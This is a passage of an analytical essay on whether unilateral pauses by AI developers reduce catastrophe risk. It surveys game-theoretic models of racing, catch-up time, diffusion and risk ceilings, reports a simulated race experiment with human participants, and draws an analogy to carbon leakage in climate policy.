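The usual reason for wanting a pause is that it would make a catastrophe less likely. On Schwarz's approach, the feature to compare is then safety, and the number of developers holding back matters only as a means to it. In the two-developer example, total risk is higher when only the careful developer restrains itself fully than when neither does. Measured by risk, the world is then further from the ideal, even though half the developers are doing what the ideal requires. The closest achievable outcome is the one with partial restraint. Schwarz's reply therefore still holds,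 but it doesn't support the inference that a lone pause must help because a universal pause would.

Some people may think that refusing to take part in a reckless race is good in itself, so a lone pause would always have something in its favour. On Schwarz's approach, though, the value of refusing would be only one term in the sum, and in this example it would have to outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. Others may regard the refusal as a duty that no gain in safety could override, but that reason for pausing would not depend on getting closer to an ideal.

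### The burden on both sides

The examples of the car, the pills and the divided units of effort prove that the approximation claim has exceptions, but not how common they are. The examples were easy to find partly because their inventors could choose the details. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes the consequence as uncertainty about whether partial moves towards an ideal make the world better or worse when the full ideal isn't reached.

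This uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. A supporter of a lone pause can't assume it would improve things just because universal restraint would. But a company that keeps going can't use the same reasoning to show that a pause would do harm, since a partial move with unclear effects may well be good. The objection doesn't make universal restraint a bad goal either. Wiens argues in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that the theory of second best doesn't refute the general claim that ideals can be appropriate targets for reform.

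If Hammerton and Patra are right, being closer to the ideal can still be evidence that things are better when each part of the ideal helps independently of the others. One more developer's pause is weaker evidence of improvement when its rivals gain more from the pause and their systems are more dangerous.

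## What one developer's slowdown does to total risk

How much rivals gain from a pause, and how much danger that adds, depends on how AI progress works. When one developer slows down, several things happen:

- It has more time to learn about safety before it builds each more powerful system.
- The world spends longer with the systems that already exist, which carry some danger of their own.
- Its stock of chips keeps growing, so it can move faster when it restarts.
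- Its rivals catch up.
- If those rivals take fewer precautions, more of the most advanced systems come from careless developers.

The economist Li Gan built mathematical models of these effects in two papers from November 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a following one, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing companies. In these models, restraint by one party can make the world much safer or more dangerous, depending largely on when the slowdown comes.

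The numbers below describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The most important input is a 75% chance that AI irreversibly escapes human control if developers go at full speed. Gan notes that other forecasters have put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

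### A slowdown without rivals

Both papers cover a takeoff period that starts when AI can do all the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. A developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, making models more capable, and researching safety. Its total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

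If the developer spends a share x of its compute on making models more capable, then

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

Because progress depends on the square root of compute, four times the compute only doubles the speed of progress. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold from start to end because better models speed up research. At full speed the developer spends 50% of its compute on capability and 5% on safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 of those months and the second half only three.

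The danger at any moment, called the hazard, is the chance per month of a catastrophe:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64%. Nobody has measured how much real safety research reduces risk, so Gan chose this rate to fit another AI Futures Project judgment, that a system of risk assessments could lower the 75% to about 40%.

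Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper, uses these equations to work out what a month's delay is worth to a developer with no rivals. If the developer afterwards continues along the same path as before, a month's pause reduces the total hazard by roughly

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the danger from the existing model while everyone waits. At the start of takeoff this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so the month is well worth taking. The value falls as takeoff goes on, and by month 16 it is negative. By then the existing model is dangerous, and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to prevent. A pause can therefore do harm even without rivals, if it comes too late or if the developer learns nothing from it.

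This calculation leaves out the compute that accumulates during the pause. After a year, the developer has four times as much compute, so it can carry out its original plan with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving much more for safety research or customers. In the companion paper, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its research compute to safety during the pause, and then carries out its original plan lowers its risk from 75% to 15%.

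A developer could instead use the extra compute to go faster. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start followed by a faster restart lowers risk by almost five percentage points even if safety research is useless, because the developer spends less time at the dangerous levels. But Gan assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the accumulated compute could make an otherwise useful pause harmful. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that compute left unused during an international agreement "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves".

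### How long a lead lasts

In the two-country model, the follower starts six months behind. It races at full speed whatever the leader does, and it accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader would at full speed. If its capability is F_B, then

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The last term is diffusion, the part of the follower's progress that comes from knowledge the leader developed. For example, the AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In Gan's scenario, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

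This makes a lead last longer than it seems. While the leader keeps moving, the follower has plenty to copy. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy as the follower gets closer, until it has to rely on its own slower research. Gan calls the number of months that a halted leader stays ahead the catch-up time. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and the gap is G when the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG. It reaches zero after

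catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Without diffusion, the catch-up time would equal the lead. If diffusion supplies four times as much progress as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is about twice the lead, so a country six months ahead could stop for about a year before the follower caught up.

Gan inferred the 81% from two AI Futures Project estimates rather than measuring it. The project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumed six months and 12 months, and calculated how much diffusion they implied. In a simpler version of the calculation, a six-month lead implies 80%, a four-month lead 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

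The leader in this model is also a whole country whose companies all pause together. One company pausing alone would have less time before a rival caught up, because a domestic rival may have as much compute and little need to copy. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute and gets nothing from diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because compute has grown since the leader was at the same stage. By the same formula, a two-month lead would last about 1.8 months, only slightly longer than the six weeks for which Anthropic delayed its next model.

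The follower's compute accumulates too. Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly breaks the agreement. It would need 12 months to catch up if it did so at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same over those two years, but the time needed to close it roughly halves. In Gan's main example, this makes a joint pause cost more to monitor than it is worth to either country after about 19 months.

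### When the leader slows down alone

Gan then compares several ways for the leader to hold back while the follower keeps racing. The table also shows which country causes the catastrophe. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Total risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total risk if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
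| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on capability, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Keeps racing, but spends 25% on safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

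In all but the last column, the danger from both countries ends when either of them completes takeoff. On that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers total risk from 80% to 29%. The leader pauses at the start of takeoff, when its model is not yet very dangerous, and moves its research compute to safety. The follower catches up just as the pause ends. But the leader restarts with four times its original compute, and the follower has nothing left to copy. At the same capability, the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed, so the leader soon pulls ahead again.

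In the model, the pause lowers the risk caused by the leader by 48 points and the risk caused by the follower by another three. The follower spends the whole pause catching up to a level at which its systems are only starting to become dangerous, and it gains an extra year of safety knowledge in that time.

Joint restraint can lower the risk much more than unilateral restraint, mainly because it can last longer. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower the risk to 27%, hardly better than the 29% the leader achieves alone. A 24-month joint pause would lower it to 7%, but a leader that paused alone for more than a year would fall behind.

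The leader can also pause longer if it does more to protect its secrets. Halving diffusion would extend the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and lower the risk from 29% to 18%. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet keep their models safe from a determined state, so racing ahead might deliver superhuman AI to China soon after the United States builds it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when it matters most.

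These results also depend on the length of takeoff. If it lasts 36 months rather than 18, racing leads to catastrophe 87% of the time, and the best 12-month pause lowers this only to 49%. That pause starts much later, in month 15.

### Why slowing down late can backfire

The two rules at the bottom of the table increase total risk. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe per month, and a developer that reaches it has to slow down until it has learned enough to go faster. A lag on research models requires the developer to do its AI research with months-old models. If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would lower its risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. But with the follower racing, the ceiling raises total risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

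Both rules cause most of their delay late in takeoff. In the companion paper, the ceiling has no effect until month 13, because the hazard is below it until then. The lag matters most when models are improving quickly, which also happens near the end. Capability and danger are both high by then, and the leader's delay gives the follower time to reach the same levels with much less safety knowledge.

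If the leader races instead, it finishes while the follower is still well behind. Gan assumes that the danger ends once the leader finishes, so the follower never builds its most dangerous systems. The ceiling keeps the leader from finishing. It is harmful restraint in the strict sense because it lowers the risk caused by the leader by 18 points, from 67% to 49%, but raises the risk caused by the follower by 34 points, from 13% to 47%.

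The leader keeps its lead under both rules, though under the ceiling the follower comes within six weeks of catching up. So a developer can't show that a slowdown is harmless just by showing that it would stay ahead.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, arguing that going too fast is most dangerous then and that smarter AI systems could by that point help with safety. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the timing from the standpoint of people alive today. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy for many input values is to move quickly to human-level AI and pause briefly before fully deploying it.

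Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, so it leaves out the benefit of smarter systems. The companion paper relaxes this assumption for a developer without rivals. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, and half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Either change alone makes little difference. The problem of the follower remains, but these results mean that the scenario favours early pauses partly by assumption.

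The result for the ceiling also depends on how a developer obeys it. In Gan's simulations, the developer has to slow down and moves the spare compute to safety. The AI Futures Project's version would also let companies stay under the limit in other ways, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves or using a safer but less efficient design. Its example lag is also shorter, at nine months rather than the 21 in the companion paper. So the 97% is good evidence that a badly timed slowdown can do harm, but weak evidence against risk ceilings in general.

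### If the first arrival doesn't end the danger

So far, the model has assumed that the first country to complete takeoff makes everyone safe, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other country's. Gan stresses that the model does not prove this. The invented two-developer example made a similar assumption, that only the company that finished first could cause a catastrophe.

The last column of the table shows the results without that assumption, when the follower continues until it finishes too. Racing then leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, and the 12-month pause lowers this only to 94%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from about 1% to about 6%, a large relative improvement, but catastrophe remains very likely. Most of the remaining risk comes from the follower's final months, which the leader's pause does little to make safer.

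The rules that were harmful no longer raise total risk, which is 99% under the ceiling, the same as in a race, and 97% under the lag. The follower now builds its most dangerous systems whether or not the leader finishes first, so it gains no new opportunity when the leader finishes late.

The best option in the table also changes. If the danger ends when the first developer finishes, spending 5% of compute on capability is much better than spending 0.85%, the least that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes. If the follower finishes too, 0.85% is better, with a risk of 67% rather than 86%. Takeoff lasts almost four years at that pace. The leader's slowness makes the follower safer by giving it less to copy and more time to learn about safety.

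Sharing safety research would also make a pause much more effective. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 12-month pause would lower total risk to 47% instead of 94%, even if both countries finished.

A company that wants to stay ahead for the sake of safety has to explain what happens after it builds advanced AI first. A long delay could be harmful if being first would let the company protect people from everyone else's AI, but the company gives up much less by slowing down if its rivals would still go on to build equally dangerous systems.

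### Three competing companies

The other paper models how companies in the same country respond to each other. Each of three companies decides what share of its compute to spend on capability. They all spend 5% on safety, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, such as dominating the market. The prize is worth three times what each company has whether or not it wins. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a company that finishes a year before two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if they all finish together.

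A company that delays by a month on its own loses about 2.75% of its expected value: 0.25% because its profits arrive later and 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. If all three companies delay together, each loses only the 0.25%, because none becomes less likely to win. Together they also remove three times as much danger as one company can. A company that delays alone therefore loses 11 times as much value for a third of the reduction in danger, which makes the ratio of benefit to loss 33 times lower.

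Gan adjusted the value of a head start until each company chose to spend 50% of its compute on capability, so the speed of the race is another input. Under the common limit that would be best for the three companies together, each would spend at most 0.06% of its compute on capability. Takeoff would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

| Share that one company spends on capability | Rivals' response | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
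|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one company alone cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Most of this 18-point drop comes from the first company's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four points.

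When one of the three companies slows down, it achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that the common rule would. The reduction is less than a third, even with some help from its rivals, because making one company safe matters less when the other two would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Restraint by the second and third companies would reduce risk more than restraint by the first.

The kind of harm found in the two-country case can't arise in this model, because the companies are equally careful at any given speed and finishing first doesn't protect anyone from the others. One company's restraint could increase total risk only if it made rivals go faster.

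Gan works out when they would. Let Π be the value of the prize and B the value each company has whoever wins it. Starting from an even race between N companies, a small amount of restraint by one makes the others speed up if

Π / B < N(N − 2)

and slow down if Π / B is larger than that. When one company drops back, each of the others has a better chance of winning. With three or more companies, this can make a further head start more valuable, because the race is closer to a contest between two. But a company that expects to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. The larger the prize, the more this second effect matters.

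With two companies, the right side is zero, so the rival always slows down. It rises to 3 with three companies and 15 with five, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more companies. Gan's main scenario has three companies and a prize exactly three times B, so a tiny amount of restraint has no effect on rivals, while the larger cuts in the table make them slow down.

In this scenario, near-total restraint by one company would reduce the risk even if its rivals responded in the worst possible way. If the company cut its share to 0.06% and both rivals raised theirs to 95%, the maximum the model allows, the risk would be about 68%, compared with 75% in the original race.

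## How rivals respond when one developer stops

Rivals' responses had only a small effect on risk in Gan's three-company model. Real companies, however, can watch each other and change their plans, so a stop could set off a larger response or none. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The harm in step 3 depends on what companies that would prefer a joint pause do when one of them stops alone.

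### A race that either company can end

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing a dangerous technology. Both advance at the same speed, and a company that stops can't restart. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends only on the more advanced technology, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

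If each company sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push the technology only up to a ceiling. Each small advance raises a company's profits by some percentage but also brings some chance of disaster. The ceiling is the first point at which that chance is at least as large as the percentage gain in profits, for a company that is level with its rival and expects the rival to advance no further. A company that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Either company can therefore end the race there, and neither gains by going on. There is also a floor, the point at which a company would stop if its rival had never started.

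In one example, the ceiling is

(1/κ) × ln((m + c/2) / λ₀)

Here m is how fast a company's market grows as its technology improves, c is how strongly its market share depends on being ahead, and the danger starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. With m = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, companies whose market shares don't depend on who is ahead (c = 0) stop at a technology level of about 1.0. If c = 1, they stop somewhere between about 1.9 and about 3.5, so rivalry can carry the technology more than three times as far.

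In this model, stopping alone can be futile, but it can't add to the danger, because the rival that carries on is no more reckless than the company that stopped. When a careful developer has a reckless rival, stopping may do harm if the rival doesn't follow.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one company stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, the stopped company's profits shrink, and a disaster can still happen.

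In their main numerical example, the companies have already reached the point where each would stop if the other did. If the unit of time is a year, racing for a year raises a company's own profits by about 65%, lowers its rival's by about 22% and brings a 63% chance of disaster. Their formulas give these values:

| What happens | Value to the company, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
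| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 0.74 |
| It stops first, and its rival stops on finding out, after a year on average | 4.68 |
| Its rival has stopped, and it stops on finding out, after a year on average | 6.88 |

Racing forever is stable only if the average delay is at least 15 years. With a shorter delay, a company can gain by changing its plan alone. When the average delay is one year, stopping first is much better than racing forever, but stopping second is better still. The result is a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both companies and each hopes the other will stop first. When news travels fast, stopping second brings little advantage, so the companies don't wait long. They overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

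AI companies would probably learn of a rival's stop well within 15 years. But a public announcement would not be conclusive, as the news in the model is, because a company could announce a stop and secretly continue.

### When a rival may never stop

Each company may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Trust, in this part of the model, is the probability p that the rival is willing to. With an average delay of one year, stopping first is better than racing forever if

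4.68p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18

which requires p to be at least 11%. The companies might instead both plan to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Stopping on the date is better than waiting if

10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 6.88p + 1.18(1 − p)

which requires p to be at least 12%. Both thresholds are low because racing forever is nearly worthless in this example. They move in opposite directions as detection gets faster:

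| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6.3% |

With a three-year delay, both companies race forever if trust is low (below 7.5%), and disaster is certain. If trust is intermediate (between 7.5% and 24%), stopping together immediately and racing forever are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If trust is high (above 24%), racing forever is no longer stable. Two willing companies may still fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises.

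When companies can quickly detect that a rival has stopped, stopping first works better because a willing rival soon follows. But stopping together becomes harder, because each company loses little by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes three years, they could stop together. If it takes one year, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and they race to disaster. If it takes three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

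Faster detection would help a developer considering unilateral restraint, because that developer would be stopping first. However, it may undermine a common stopping date that nobody can enforce.

### Pauses that companies can reverse

A company can delay a training run by six weeks and then rejoin the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets companies choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than full speed. Danger arises only when the leading company is above the threshold, and it persists there even during a pause because the technology already exists.

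The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these is stable depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are three regions:

- **Only racing is stable** if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).
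- **Racing and pacing are both stable** if it is between that and (1 − g)α.
- **Only pacing is stable** if it is above (1 − g)α.

The hazard here is an average that gives less weight to dangers further in the future. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both companies race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β to its rival's, so pacing together is better only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). A company whose rival will race whatever happens loses β either way. It gives up the full (1 − g)α by slowing down, so the hazard must be greater than when both pace to make slowing down worthwhile.

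In an example from the middle region, with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a hazard of 0.9, a company with a small lead slows down and lets its rival draw level. This benefits the company only if the rival then slows down too. The company's payoff is 0.345 if it never slows, 0.370 if it slows and the rival does too, and 0.340 if it slows and the rival keeps racing.

When pacing is stable, the follower races to catch up, while the leader follows a stopping rule that sets how far above the safety threshold it goes before pausing. The leader may pause immediately, race a little further first, or never pause. If it pauses, it waits for its rival and for safety to catch up, and then both companies advance only as fast as safety improves. If safety is too far behind, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so both companies keep racing.

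This kind of cooperation requires the leader to give up its lead. A careful developer might refuse because it thinks its rival's systems are more dangerous than its own, a difference the model leaves out. But the companies in the model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that also cared about harm to society would be more willing to slow down.

Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, one threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. Nobody in the model controls g, but a real developer could try to raise it by publishing safety research that its rivals can use.

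Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If rivals can see a new system only when a company releases it, after a lag of length L, a company that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. Its rival can then race too, but the company that cheated keeps its lead. In the middle region, pacing is therefore stable only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest workable lag is about 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, and about 0.61 if it is 0.9. When disaster is more likely, starting a race is more dangerous, so a company is less tempted to cheat.

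Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Faster detection hindered cooperation in their first paper, but it doesn't here, because a company that has slowed down can speed up again if it catches its rival cheating. It therefore has less need to wait for proof before slowing down.

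### What people did in a simulated race

Both papers work out what perfectly rational companies would do, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed real people. They recruited 338 participants online, paired them up and asked each to play a company. In every round, a participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and participants did not know when it would end.

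The winner received a prize worth far more than any single round. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns:

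- **Copying the opponent.** If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so rose by 84% or 90%, depending on the analysis. (These figures are for participants who were level and had just chosen Safe.)
- **Falling behind.** After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% in one analysis (p = 0.048) and 27% in another (p = 0.11).

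The first pattern is fairly strong. The second is weaker than the paper's title implies, barely reaching statistical significance in one analysis and missing it in the other. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients point slightly the other way.

The experiment can't show how much an AI company would respond to a rival's restraint. The participants had no shareholders, staff or regulators, and their risks fell only on themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. The experiment does suggest that people match a rival's risk-taking even without commercial pressure. If companies behave similarly, a leader's restraint could make its rival more careful, both by setting a safer example and by leaving the rival less far behind.

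### Rivals' own reasons to stop

A rival might also stop because it too fears a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

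In the version where the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. The formulas then show how large C must be before a state prefers to pause:

| State's chance of winning if both do the same | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
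| 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 90% | Any C | C above 1.0 |
| 10% | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |

A state that is far behind has the least reason to pause, since it would probably lose anyway and racing greatly improves its chances. If C is 2, a leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it is what opponents of unilateral restraint fear.

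Yet the leader's lone pause reduces the risk of catastrophe in this case from 15% to 5%, because the leader still wins two times out of three. If the states are level, a lone pause reduces the risk only to 12%. These figures are based on both states' systems being equally dangerous when they race. If the risk from the pausing state's own system when it races stays at 15%, its pause increases the overall risk only if its rival's system has more than a 24% chance of causing a catastrophe when the states are level, or more than 58% when the pausing state has the 90% lead.

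The case for a stable moratorium also requires governments to believe that a catastrophe would do enough harm. Roussel and colleagues take open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that concern is rising, but admit that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited. They also assume that each state decides only once and that the race ends when either state succeeds.

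Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue more broadly that racing to build AI that matches the best humans at everything isn't in any country's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and revise its payoffs in three steps:

| Outcome for a country | At first | Revised | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
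| Both race | 2 | 1 | Racing makes war, misuse and loss of control likelier |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | A lead may not bring lasting dominance, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres |
| Neither races | 3 | 5 | Cooperation reduces the risks further |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | – |

With the revised payoffs, each country prefers to hold back if the other does. This depends on the last change, because after only the first two, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the other country does. The argument therefore holds only if a race is dangerous and cooperation is worth more to each country than racing alone.

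Even with the final payoffs, a country does better by racing if its rival is sure to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that when one country holds back, its rival becomes less likely to race, partly because it has less to fear. They also argued in July 2025 that no real race to such AI was under way, since governments were investing little and researchers still moved freely between countries. That evidence is now old, and a year later employees of the leading companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

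### Pausing from behind

The Effective Altruism Forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a developer with no hope of winning the AI race should stop and prove to the leading developer that it has stopped. It would lose anyway, and the leader could then slow down and make its system safer. The argument depends on the laggard preferring a win by the leader to an AI takeover, and on second place having little value. The leader must also be able to verify the pause and stay ahead if the laggard resumes.

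The moratorium model supports this argument. Suppose C is 2 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. If the laggard races, the leader's best response is to race too, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe and gives the laggard a payoff of −0.13. If the laggard commits to a pause, the leader prefers to pause as well. The risk falls to zero, and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.20. But once the leader has paused, the laggard could get 0.29 by racing again, so the leader has to be sure the laggard won't.

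In the model with reversible pauses, the same strategy can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh note that a follower who slows down makes the leader less willing to pause immediately. In the example where pacing and racing are both stable, the hazard is a constant 0.9. If the follower stops for good, the leader's payoff is 0.526 from racing and 0.5 from pacing itself, so it races. The leader would have slowed down in exchange for its rival slowing down, but this rival has stopped regardless of what the leader does.

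The two models differ on what a leader loses by pausing. In the moratorium model, a leader loses nothing if its rival has also paused, so removing its fear of being overtaken is enough to make it pause. In the other model, the leader still gives up profit growth. A laggard that wants a profit-seeking leader to slow down should therefore make its own pause conditional on the leader's.

The post's author mostly abandoned the argument in May 2026, arguing that AI progress may not be smooth enough for it to work and that a short pause probably wouldn't solve alignment. A pause could still reduce the risk without eliminating it, so the second objection isn't decisive. A greater difficulty for AI companies is that every developer behind the leader would have to pause. If only one does, the leader still has to stay ahead of the others.

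## Carbon leakage and the leakage of AI capability

Nobody has measured how rivals respond when one AI developer holds back. Climate economists have studied a similar question for decades, because some countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions while others don't, and part of what one country avoids emitting may reappear in another. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it with the leakage rate:

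leakage rate = increase in emissions elsewhere / reduction by the countries that cut

Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the policy. If a group of countries emits 100 million tonnes less and the rest of the world emits 12 million tonnes more, the leakage rate is 12%, and world emissions still fall by 88 million tonnes. At a rate of 100% the policy leaves world emissions unchanged, and above 100% it raises them.

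### How emissions leak

The most familiar channel is relocated production. A carbon price makes steel and cement more expensive to produce, so foreign companies that don't pay it win customers. In the longer run, companies may also build new factories abroad.

Emissions can also leak through fuel prices, even if no factory moves. Countries that cut their emissions buy less coal, oil and gas, so world prices fall and other countries burn more.

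Leakage can also be negative, meaning that emissions elsewhere fall too. For example, a carbon price encourages companies to develop cleaner technology, which other countries may then adopt. In *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, Golombek and Hoel (2004) identified cases where this reduces emissions in countries not bound by a climate agreement.

Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014) showed in *Negative Leakage* that taxing carbon in one industry can also reduce emissions in others. Suppose a government raises the carbon tax only on electricity. Power companies replace coal with solar panels and wind turbines, which take capital and workers to build. If this draws enough capital and workers away from other industries, those industries shrink and emit less. Their paper *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* showed that whenever leakage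 is negative in their model, the tax makes people worse off, before counting the benefit of lower emissions.

Leakage can approach 100% when the total is fixed. The EU's Emissions Trading System requires power stations and heavy industry to hold a permit for each tonne they emit, and it limits the number of permits. If a Danish power station emits less, somebody else can use its permits. In *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries*, Greaker, Golombek and Hoel (2018) therefore expected extra Nordic policies for these industries mostly to move emissions around the EU, although they noted that a recent rule change had made the leakage less than total.

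### How large is carbon leakage?

Most estimates of carbon leakage come from simulations of the world economy with and without a climate policy. The Energy Modeling Forum gave several economic models the same starting data and simulated a coalition of rich countries cutting world emissions by 10%. The modelling teams then repeated the simulations with a border carbon adjustment, which charges imports for the carbon emitted in making them and refunds the charge on exports. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, summarises the results.

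*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed simulations of schemes like the EU's.

| Source | Leakage rate | With a border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Project on Climate Agreements | 5% to 19%, mean 12% | 2% to 12%, mean 8% |
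| Branger and Quirion | Typically 5% to 25%, mean 14% | Typically −5% to 15%, mean 6% |
| Chen and colleagues | −8% to 90%, mean 27% | About 8 percentage points lower |

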